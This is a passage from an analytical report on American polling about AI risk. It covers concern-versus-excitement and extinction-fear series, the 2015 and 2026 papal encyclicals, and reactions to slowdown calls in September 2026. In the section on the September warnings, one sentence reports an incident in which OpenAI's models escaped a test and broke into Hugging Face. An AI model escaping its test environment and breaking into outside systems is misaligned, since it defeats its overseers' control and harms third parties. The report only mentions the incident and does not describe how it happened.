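| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 14-point rise between December 2022 and August 2023 is far too large to be due to chance. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the other surveys had similar margins of error, a change of more than about 2.5 points between any two would be statistically significant. Since August 2023 the share has stayed between 50% and 52%.

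The samples are good because Pew Research Center (2025) recruits respondents by drawing home addresses at random, whereas many online pollsters rely on volunteers. The wording changed once, after the 2021 survey, which had 10,260 responses according to AI Impacts. That survey described "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave speech and picture recognition as examples. The 2022 result was almost the same, and the jump came later, between two surveys with identical wording.

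Between the two surveys, the "equally both" share fell by 10 points and the "more excited" share by 5. Many people with mixed feelings about AI seem to have become more concerned than excited, a smaller change of mind than the headline figure suggests.

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but groups within the public have moved in opposite directions. Republicans and Democrats have moved apart, as described earlier, and so have age groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years after 2021, while concern among adults under 30 is still rising.

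### Fear of extinction fell and came back

On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned in that poll and in seven later ones.

| Interviews | People | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
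| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first poll had an obvious weakness, because respondents read about the pause letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" just before the extinction question. After criticism on social media, YouGov ran a second poll a few days later. It asked the extinction question before any mention of a pause, listed AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that it was impossible. The result was again 46%, so question order had not produced it.

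The 46% of Americans who were concerned about AI were not necessarily very worried, because people evidently call themselves "somewhat concerned" even when they worry little. In the same poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity.

Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% for late 2024, down from 46%. That fall is well outside the margin of error on the change, which is about 4 points. The first poll was so large that it adds little to that margin. The individual steps are less certain. YouGov (2023) found 43% in November 2023, and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found 39% the following March. That drop is within the margin of error, as is the next drop.

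The decline was also slow, with only 3 of the 10 points gone by November 2023, after 33 weeks. An effect with the four-day half-life of a campaign ad would have vanished by May. Continued news about AI may have slowed the decline. The level may also have been 36% before the pause letter, but nobody had asked the question then.

Fear had fallen to 37% in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025), but the drop did not last. By late June YouGov (2025) found 43%, a rise just larger than its margin of error of about 5.7 points. YouGov's *AI* (2026) found 45% in the spring of 2026, which is indistinguishable from the first reading.

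YouGov's poll of 2,177 people between 18 February and 1 March 2026 does not belong in this series. It found 41% concerned about human extinction, but the question was about "a technology", not AI. Since AI is a technology, concern should logically have been at least as high as the 45% found for AI a month later. The gap could be chance, but the April 2023 poll had the same pattern: 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, and 46% about AI causing it. People seem more likely to say they are worried when a question names a specific danger. A chart that places the 41% between the 43% of June 2025 and the 45% of April 2026 would wrongly show a dip in concern about AI.

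The people who worry in 2026 are probably not all the people who worried in 2023. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern among liberals at 61%, up from 42% in 2023, and among conservatives at 44%, compared with 45%. If liberals are about a quarter of the public, their change alone would add nearly 5 points to the national figure. A memory of the 2023 warnings coming back would not be expected to pick out one political side. (New warnings in September 2026 may account for part of the liberal rise.)

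### More harm than good

Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). If each poll had a margin of error as wide as 4 points, a change would have to exceed 5.7 points to be statistically significant. The 9-point fall and the 8-point rise would both be significant, but the 1-point difference between 2023 and 2026 would not.

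As with extinction, the total was nearly the same in 2026 as in 2023, but the mix of people behind it had changed. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If that age group is a fifth of all adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from about 42% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, then risen to 37% in 2026. Young adults were becoming more negative while the national figure was still at its low.

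The 2026 rise in concern seems to reflect worry about jobs more than a delayed response to the scientists' warnings. In the same survey, the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a slightly larger rise among all adults, from 56% expecting fewer job opportunities in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. September's calls for a slowdown can't explain the rise, because Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* had already covered Gallup's figures in July.

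### Why unease can hold while fear of extinction drops

People can be more concerned than excited about AI for many reasons, most of which come up in ordinary life. In March 2025, YouGov found 58% of Americans very concerned about deepfakes, 53% about the loss of privacy and 48% about the replacement of jobs. Only 14% were very concerned that AI would end the human race. People are regularly reminded of the first three dangers, whereas fear of extinction depends on news that comes in bursts, so general unease should last longer.

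In an April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organization that polls Americans on AI, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly linked to worrying about it in daily life than expecting extinction was. Only 4% of respondents picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

The two questions also measure different things. The concern-or-excitement question measures concern relative to excitement, so the "more concerned" share can rise when excitement falls, even if nobody becomes more afraid. The extinction question is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people may be answering how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel.

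As fear of extinction faded, general unease about AI also dipped on one measure, YouGov's question about whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative.

| Interviews | Effects on society will be negative | Concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 42% | 39% |
| November–December 2024 | 34% | 36% |
| March 2025 | 40% | 37% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 46% | 45% |

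The fall from 42% to 34% is larger than the margin of error, so pessimism about society was unusually low in the winter of 2024–25. Fear of extinction was also unusually low at about that time. Pew Research Center interviewed people in August 2024 and June 2025, so it would have missed a dip that lasted from autumn to spring. Concern may therefore have held less steady after its rise in 2023 than Pew's four near-identical readings suggest.

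General pessimism about AI rose first, by 6 points between December 2024 and March 2025, while fear of extinction rose by only 1. By June both had risen by another 6 or 7 points. None of the major warnings came in those months, and the superintelligence statement came four months later. Answers to the extinction question probably depend partly on people's mood about AI in general. A fading effect of the 2023 warnings can explain why fear of extinction fell, but not why it rose again.

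### Polls taken close to a warning

The long-running surveys were conducted months apart. A few pollsters happened to be surveying people within days of a warning, so fewer other events could explain any change in opinion they found.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll mentioned earlier, in which 61% of Americans saw a threat to humanity and 22% disagreed (Slashdot, *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*), came out on 17 May 2023, 13 days before the extinction statement. Two polls followed within a week of the statement. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), 55% of 2,000 people interviewed on 1–5 June agreed with the one-sentence statement, 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. Rethink Priorities (2023) interviewed 2,407 people on 2–3 June and estimated 59% agreement and 26% disagreement. These results don't show that the statement persuaded anyone, because nobody had tested its wording on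 the public beforehand.

However, both pollsters asked another question in April and again in June. In identically worded questions, support for "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" was 57% in April and 56% in June. The April figure comes from only a third of YouGov's 1,000 respondents, so a shift of less than about 6 points would have gone undetected.

The other comparison is much better, with about 2,400 people in each survey. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. The share who worried only a little or not at all was 72% in April and 68% in June. A randomly chosen adult from the June survey had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the April survey, where 50% would mean no difference. Rethink Priorities could not rule out that the true change was negligible. Hinton's departure from Google, the Reuters/Ipsos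 headlines and the extinction statement all came between the two surveys, and together they moved everyday worry by a few points at most.

Support for a pause may have faded faster. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, 69% backed a six-month pause in a question that mentioned the letter's signers and their fears. A few days later, YouGov put the same question to a third of the 1,000 respondents in another poll, and 61% backed the pause. The drop is larger than sampling error, but the second group had just answered questions about nine ways humanity could end, and YouGov had limited that poll to citizens. These differences may explain the drop.

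Pollsters also moved quickly after the superintelligence statement of 22 October 2025, with YouGov interviewing 1,770 adults for Yahoo from the 23rd to the 27th. Android Central reported the results under the headline *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), but 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A sizable group must hold both views, which is possible but suggests that many people had not thought hard about either. These questions were not part of the extinction series, so there are no earlier results to compare them with. The closest readings in that series are 43% in June 2025 and 45% in the spring of 2026, so any effect the statement had on opinion was not detectable in that figure five months later.

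### ChatGPT or the warnings?

The largest lasting change in any of these polls is the 14-point step of 2023, but the release of ChatGPT is a strong alternative explanation to the warnings. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and within months AI had gone from a specialist subject to something anyone could try. The release and the warnings came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

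| Date | Event or poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | Pew Research Center | 38% more concerned than excited |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | 41% expect more harm than good |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 28% worry a fair amount or more |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton's departure confirmed | |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
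| 2–3 June 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 32% worry a fair amount or more |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | Pew Research Center | 52% more concerned than excited |

The December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release and found no change from 2021. This rules out only an instant reaction to the product, since few people had used it by then. The next survey came 32 weeks later. ChatGPT was available throughout that period, and the major warnings began after the first 13 weeks.

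The Monmouth poll is the only one here from those first 13 weeks, and it suggests that public concern came from ChatGPT, or at least not from the warnings. Rethink Priorities cites it as finding that 41% of 805 people expected more harm than good from AI, 46% expected equal amounts and 9% expected more good. That was two months before the pause letter, and the results almost exactly match what Gallup found later in 2023. But Monmouth used an alarming description of AI, "computers that can think for themselves". When Rethink Priorities used a different wording in April, after the pause letter, only 31% expected more harm and 48% expected more good. Because wording alone can move a figure by 10 points, the match between Monmouth and Gallup is weak evidence that the warnings didn't raise concern.

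ChatGPT could have changed opinion through use or through news about it, but use looks too rare to explain the rise in concern. In YouGov's June 2023 poll, about 20% of adults used AI tools at least weekly, and 42% had never used them. If weekly users alone had changed their minds, 14 of every 20 would have had to become mainly concerned, which is hard to believe because weekly users in 2025 were far more positive about AI than everyone else. Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023) also found that Americans' knowledge of AI, and how often they thought they encountered it, had hardly changed in two years.

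In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of frequent AI users were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction from AI, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Age probably explains some of that gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned.

The rise in concern most likely came through the news, which in early 2023 covered ChatGPT and the warnings together, often in the same article. The pause letter was itself a response to models like GPT-4, and it would have reached far fewer people if chatbots had not already been in the headlines. Opinion shifted little between April and June, which suggests that Hinton's departure and the extinction statement contributed little to the rise. Much of it had probably happened by late April, although a different question measured the April to June shift, and coverage in June and July could have added more. The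 pause letter was published during the period when concern was probably rising, but its effect can't be isolated because no repeated survey question was asked in the weeks just before it.

Comparing countries could in principle help separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. People in many countries gained access to ChatGPT at about the same time, but newspapers did not give the open letters equal space everywhere. A country with heavy use and little coverage of the warnings would be a natural comparison. The comparison would need answers to an identically worded question from before and after the spring of 2023, and the European evidence falls short of that. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reported overwhelming agreement in the United States and Europe that AI needs careful management, but the panel it planned to question again, first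 surveyed in 2018, was American. For Britain, Dreksler and colleagues found only mixed evidence on how feelings about AI were changing. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes rising worry there, but it appeared in the week of the September 2026 warnings, more than three years after the 2023 letters.

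## Papal encyclicals on climate in 2015 and on AI in 2026

Catholics have more reason than other people to hear a pope's warning and take it seriously, so if their opinions change while other people's do not, the pope is a likely cause. Pollsters had no such group for the open letters of 2023, which were meant for everybody.

Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical on the environment, on 18 June 2015. It is the closest precedent for Pope Leo's 2026 encyclical on AI because several American research groups surveyed people before and after Francis published it.

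### How far the climate message reached

In his 2015 encyclical, Francis cited the scientific consensus that people are changing the climate, stressed the harm to the poor and called action a moral duty. American Catholics were already divided on climate change along party lines. Pew Research Center's *Catholics Divided Over Global Warming* (2015), released just before the encyclical, found that their views broadly matched the general public's. It also found that 62% of Catholic Democrats accepted that people were warming the planet, compared with 24% of Catholic Republicans.

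*New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical on climate change* (2015) reports a poll from mid-July, a month after the encyclical came out, in which fewer than one in three Americans, and 40% of Catholics, knew about it. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) adds that only 23% of the Catholics who knew about it, or about 9% of all Catholics, had heard about it at Mass.

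News coverage of the pope's views reached more Catholics over the summer. By October it had reached 56% of them, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015). When asked how much the pope's views had influenced their own, 6% said a lot, 6% some and 23% a little. These answers are weak evidence because people often misjudge what changed their minds.

### Opinion in the spring and autumn of 2015

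The best-known result comes from George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015), for which researchers at George Mason and Yale surveyed the same people in the spring and again in early October. The panel had 905 people, according to Commonweal, a Catholic magazine.

| | Spring 2015 | October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans: global warming is happening | 62% | 66% |
| Catholics: global warming is happening | 64% | 74% |
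| Catholics: certain that it is happening | 31% | 44% |

The first two rows come from Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*, which also reports that worry about warming rose by 8 points among all Americans and 11 among Catholics. If Catholics are 21% of adults, as in Li and colleagues' survey, the share of other Americans who thought warming was happening rose by only

(4 − 0.21 × 10) / 0.79 ≈ 2.4 points.

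The 10-point rise among Catholics is about four times as large. But a panel of 905 with that share of Catholics includes only about 190 of them, so the gap is close to the smallest the study could detect.

The researchers concluded that Francis had contributed to the change. But their October survey can't show how much of the encyclical's effect remained after three and a half months, because Francis visited the United States in September and spoke about climate change at the United Nations. Some respondents had probably seen him on the news recently.

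Another survey that autumn asked people directly about the encyclical. According to National Catholic Reporter, 15% of Americans said it had made them more convinced that warming was real and required action, and 3% said less convinced. Catholics answered almost identically, which is surprising if the pope had special authority over them. In the same survey, 70% of Americans believed there was solid evidence of warming, the highest share since the series began in 2008. Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* names severe droughts as another cause of that rise.

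Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, studied Catholics who went to church at least once a week, among whom the effect should have been strongest. They used a panel surveyed in March and October 2015, evidently the same one. Between the two surveys, these churchgoers shifted more than everyone else towards thinking that Congress, the president, companies and citizens should do more about warming. Those among them who had doubted in March that the planet was warming became more certain that it was.

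Only the first of these differences is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The second narrowly misses it, as does a shift towards seeing climate change as a religious issue. The group was also small, since even if 40% of the Catholics in a panel of 905 went to church every week, that would be about 75 people.

Support for climate action also rose in the comparison group. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy suggest that the pope persuaded some non-Catholics too, in which case their estimate of his influence is too low. Drought or other news could equally have raised support in both groups, and the data can't separate these explanations.

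Among the churchgoers, support for climate policy was more closely associated with changes in beliefs about the facts than with changes in beliefs about religious duty. This fits Coppock's finding that people retain new information longer than a new emphasis. It suggests that a pope who wants AI regulated might do better to explain what the systems can do than to call AI a moral issue. However, the study compared changes within the same people and did not assign them to different arguments.

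### Conservatives who heard about the encyclical

Li and colleagues surveyed people much closer to the encyclical's publication, interviewing 1,381 by telephone in the week before it and 1,374 in the two weeks after. They included extra Catholics to make that group large enough to study. In the second survey, 29% had heard of the encyclical.

On average, people who had heard of the 2015 encyclical were no more concerned about climate change than people who had not. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics showed the same pattern. The effects were small, about a third the size of the general link between being conservative and being unconcerned.

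Conservative Catholics faced a conflict between the pope and their party. Those who had heard of the encyclical rated Francis as less credible on climate change than did those who had not, while liberal Catholics who had heard of it rated him as more credible than did those who had not. Prominent Republicans had given conservatives a reason to discount him. Jeb Bush, a Catholic running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from the pope, and Rick Santorum, another Catholic candidate, thought the Church should leave science to scientists.

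Zaller's model predicts this when leaders disagree, but the direction of causation is uncertain. People with strong opinions about climate change may have been more likely to notice a story about it.

Li and colleagues checked this by interviewing 602 people both before and after publication. The 175 who first heard of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarized in their views on climate, and people's earlier concern strongly predicted their later concern. The changes in ratings of the pope did reappear. With so few people, the check could have missed a small effect on climate opinion, but it suggests that the encyclical changed opinions of Francis more than opinions on climate.

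A later study in the journal *Cognition* had similar results. The encyclical did not directly influence people's beliefs about climate change but did make Francis more credible on the subject, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*.

### A reminder of the pope, and what was left later

In a national survey experiment with 1,212 American adults, researchers tested whether briefly showing people Pope Francis changed their answers about climate change. The researchers randomly chose who saw him, so differences in news habits can't explain the results. People reminded of the pope were more likely to see climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was particularly clear among Republicans. Democrats also felt more personally responsible for causing the problem and for helping to solve it.

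The reminder had a larger effect on people who already knew the pope's position. This is consistent with priming, in which a message brings something familiar to mind without teaching anything new. That gives some reason to doubt that the effect would last, since the effects of reminders and endorsements faded most in Coppock's experiments.

The two kinds of study conflict less than they seem to. In an experiment, people see the pope without hearing from critics such as Jeb Bush or a hostile radio host, whereas in June 2015 many people heard about Francis and his critics in the same week. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise measured in October may have come after news coverage became less hostile, around the time of the pope's visit.

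Landrum and a co-author (2022) reviewed published studies and available survey data. They found "small, potentially temporary, increases" in concern about climate change, in the pope's credibility and in the belief that climate change is a moral issue. They also found strong evidence that liberals and conservatives responded differently.

Eight years after *Laudato si'*, Francis published a sequel, *Laudate Deum*. About half of American Catholics still did not share his views on climate change, according to CNA's *America's Catholics weigh in on Pope Francis' climate change priorities* (2023). That figure isn't comparable to the 74% from October 2015, because agreeing with the pope means more than agreeing that the planet is warming. But it suggests that the encyclical had not converted most American Catholics.

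### What Leo wrote about AI

Leo's encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas: On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, is about human dignity. Scanlon quotes a passage from it in *Poll*, an article for the Catholic news service OSV News. Leo argues that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through relationships. They "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean."

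Leo accepts that people can use AI to relieve suffering and open new possibilities, provided they keep their capacity for relationship and love. These passages concern what people might lose by the way they use AI, whereas the 2023 statement warned of extinction. Pollsters measuring the encyclical's effect should therefore ask about dignity, work and relationships as well as fear of catastrophe.

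Many Catholics may have agreed with Leo before he wrote. In March 2026 a company that sells church management software surveyed 1,500 Americans, about a fifth of them Catholic. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) reports that Catholics were open to parishes using AI for translation, newsletters and other office work, but less open to AI that seemed to replace human relationships. This is weak evidence, because the company has an interest in the first finding and published few figures.

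Leo also had a less united church behind him than Francis had in 2015. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* compares the two popes at a similar point in their papacies.

| Share with a favorable view | Francis, 2015 | Leo, after one year |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 67% | 56% |
| All Catholics | 90% | 71% |
| Catholic Democrats | 95% | 79% |
| Catholic Republicans | 90% | 67% |

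The party gap among Catholics was 5 points for Francis and 12 for Leo. Francis fell out with conservatives over climate change, the subject of his encyclical, whereas Leo's dispute with Donald Trump began before his encyclical appeared and was mainly about the war in Iran, which Leo criticized in April 2026. Trump replied on social media that the pope was "WEAK on Crime", according to Pew Research Center's *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026).

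Pew Research Center surveyed Catholics from 26 May, the day after the encyclical was published, to 1 June. Only 19% thought Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration, though this view was much more common among Republicans than Democrats (*Catholic Republicans are far more likely than Democrats to say Pope Leo*, 2026). Among Catholic Democrats, 70% said Trump had been too critical of Leo.

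Judging by 2015, conservative Catholics resolve such a conflict by trusting the pope less. The conflict over AI was milder because most Republican voters already thought the technology was moving too fast, so Leo's position was close to their own.

### Two polls with different questions

In a poll on 9–11 May, two weeks before the AI encyclical, 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. By 29 May–1 June, a few days after it, the figure was 65%. These two figures alone do not show that the encyclical caused the drop.

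The two questions were different. In mid-May Economist/YouGov asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and offered three answers. Nearly three weeks later Economist/YouGov (2026) asked, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and added "don't know", which 12% chose. In its own article, YouGov (2026) calls the May question only "similar". The simplest correction is to leave out the people who did not know, which gives

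65 / (65 + 22 + 1) ≈ 74%.

| Interviews | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | about 11% | 71% |

With the correction, the 6-point fall becomes a 3-point rise, well inside the margin of error of about 5 points. The correction assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people without an opinion would have split like everyone else if pressed. Either way, the polls show no sign of an effect, though they could easily have missed one of 3 or 4 points.

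One change in YouGov's July figures is larger. The share of Republicans answering "too quickly" fell from 66% at the start of June to 56% in late July. With about 500 Republicans in each poll, a change has to be about 9 points to be statistically significant, so this one just qualifies. But it is also the largest of the three party changes, and picking the largest makes a chance result more likely.

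The poll after the encyclical also contained five statements about AI, two of them adapted from Leo. In the poll, 83% agreed with the statement on love, work, friendship and responsibility, and 61% agreed that we can embrace AI as long as we keep our capacity for relationship and love. Scanlon reported the second result as agreement "with Pope Leo". But YouGov had shortened the statements and did not say who made them, so respondents did not know they were agreeing with the pope.

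These results therefore measure how acceptable Leo's ideas are, not his power to persuade. Because neither statement was in an earlier poll, nobody knows whether agreement was lower before 25 May. People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with the statements at similar rates, which YouGov took as a sign that his ideas on AI divide people less than other parts of his papacy do. That conclusion about the ideas is reasonable, but the results don't show whether his name would have put off the 23% of Americans who viewed him unfavorably.

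YouGov could have tested whether naming the pope changed people's answers by naming him to a random half of the sample. Myrick and Comfort did something similar with Pope Francis in *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, giving 415 people news stories on climate change or poverty that either mentioned him or did not.

The 61% who accepted AI on the pope's conditions were also not necessarily worried about it. Only 22% agreed with the most alarming of the five statements, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

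### The same adults in winter and summer

The strongest evidence from these months is a panel survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which questioned 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of the first group, 1,241 (93%) answered again, so dropout is very unlikely to have distorted the results. The table is based on the Annenberg center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026). The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each change.

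| Answer | Feb–March, all | June–July, all | Change among the 1,241 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 10 years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 | −5.1 to +2.3 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| Government has done too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | −0.6 | −3.1 to +1.9 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 | +9.0 to +16.1 |
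| Support them | 21.3% | 14.4% | −7.1 | −10.1 to −4.0 |

The changes in opinion on AI's expected impact and on regulation are too small to distinguish from zero. The rise in demand for regulation only just misses significance, though, and the true rise could still be 5 or 6 points. Pew Research Center's late June result was almost unchanged from a year earlier, which is also consistent with little change in general opinion.

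The averages stayed flat even though some people changed their answers, because the changes went in opposite directions. The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys was 0.64 on AI's impact on the country and 0.55 on data centers, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Opinions on AI were thus fairly settled by 2026, though less so than the national averages might suggest.

Opposition to data centers rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, even though the president favored the industry. Among people over 65, it rose by 16 points. Opposition hardly depended on whether people used AI. In the summer, 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users were opposed. The two groups differed much more in their expectations for the country, with 54% of non-users and 29% of heavy users expecting a negative impact.

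The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) mentions protests in dozens of states and pauses on permits for large centers in New York and Texas. These local disputes are closer to daily life than a papal letter, and the survey is the best support in the 2026 polls for the view that experience matters more than warnings. But most people who oppose having a data center nearby probably don't live next to one, so they must have gotten much of their experience through the news.

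The exact level of opposition depends on the question. In early March, while Annenberg was finding 49% opposed, a Gallup poll found about seven in ten, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. Almost everyone in the Gallup poll took a side, whereas 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose "neither". Adults under 30 were the most opposed age group in Annenberg's poll, at 70%, but the least opposed in the Economist/YouGov poll, at 50%, and that 20-point difference is too large to be chance alone. It is less certain which groups are most opposed than that opposition rose, since Annenberg measured the rise by asking the same people the same question each time.

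The rise probably had little to do with the pope. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that opposition had already increased substantially by early April, seven weeks before the encyclical, in a survey of 2,702 registered voters.

### How large an effect the panel could have missed

The second Annenberg survey began 22 days after the encyclical. If the fading part of the encyclical's effect had a half-life of four days, like that of a campaign ad, only 2% of that part would have remained. The flat results are therefore compatible with no effect and with a large effect that lasted a week or two. They are evidence only about whether a large effect lasted into the summer.

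Even on that question the panel has little power. Suppose 29% of adults heard about *Magnifica Humanitas*, the share Li and colleagues found for *Laudato si'*, and that it moved those people by 5 points. The national change on the day is

0.29 × 5 ≈ 1.5 points.

If half of the initial shift lasted, as with the op-eds, about 0.7 points would remain in the summer. The panel's margin of error was 3.7 points, and a survey would need roughly 30,000 people to reduce it to 0.7. The data are also consistent with a rise of up to 2.3 points in the share expecting a negative impact. If that rise came entirely from the 29% who heard, it would be a lasting shift of 8 points in that group, as large as many of the effects in the experiments.

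The panel had no comparison group. Over the same months the public also read about Leo's quarrel with Trump, the data center protests and, in June, Anthropic's call for the option to slow down. Good news about AI could have cancelled a shift caused by the pope. None of the AI questions covered whether people had heard of the encyclical, so it is impossible to compare those who had with those who had not, which is the comparison Li and colleagues made.

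High starting levels explain only part of the stability. In the winter, 77% of Democrats already thought government had done too little, so that share had limited room to rise. But only 42% of the public expected AI's impact to be negative, and a successful warning could have raised that share substantially.

Catholics would be the natural group to examine, but the published tables divide people by party, age and use of AI, not by religion. At 21% of the panel, Catholics would number about 260, and the margin of error on any change in their views would be about 8 points. A Catholic breakdown would therefore probably have shown a lasting shift as large as the 10-point one in 2015, but not a much smaller one.

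## The slowdown calls of September 2026 and the president's reply

The September 2026 warnings came from people who build AI, whereas Leo had written about it as an outsider. The US president disputed the warnings within a day. Voters heard both sides almost at once, so this episode is the best chance so far to see whether disagreement among leaders divides the public over AI by party. At least seven national polls on AI came out in the next six weeks, but few repeated a question the same pollster had asked before.

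### Warnings, a denial and a softer tone

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", The Times of Israel reported. Amodei's essay followed that Saturday.

Amodei argued, in part, that AI had been advancing so fast since roughly the summer that the work of preventing risks needed time to catch up. He also pointed to the incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, and said he did not think it was a one-off. He wanted to slow progress, not halt it, and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic that its employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed with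 him in public.

On 13 September, Trump told reporters at his golf course in Ireland that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen", and that the United States had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he called the concern that AI could go rogue a "hoax". ABC News reported that he also described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy" by his political opponents.

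Trump denied the danger and separately argued that slowing down would give China the lead. A voter can accept the second argument without the first. His reply was a counter-message for the public as a whole and also a party cue for Republicans.

Pope Leo contradicted the president on 28 September. On a flight home from France, he told reporters that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that it was irresponsible to ignore them. He added that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night.

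By November the president sounded milder, though he had already said on 13 September that "we could put guardrails" on AI. According to a Reuters report headlined *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The warnings also continued. That month, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

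### The questions that can show a change

Three pollsters had asked one of their September questions before, so their results can show whether opinion moved.

| Question | Earlier reading | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% | +3 |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% | −2 |
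| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% | +19 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% | −1 |

The Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closest to a clean before-and-after comparison. It surveyed 1,277 adults from 17 to 20 September, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. The September figure was the highest since the question began in March, but this is weak evidence of a rise. If Reuters/Ipsos asked the question every month, September's was the seventh reading, which would be the highest one time in seven even if opinion had not changed.

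The warnings did reach an unusually large audience. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Only 29% had heard of *Laudato si'* in the weeks after it came out in 2015. People probably exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half of 69% would be a large audience for an argument about the pace of AI research. If the whole 3-point rise came from people who had followed the story, their views shifted by about

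3 / 0.69 ≈ 4.3 points.

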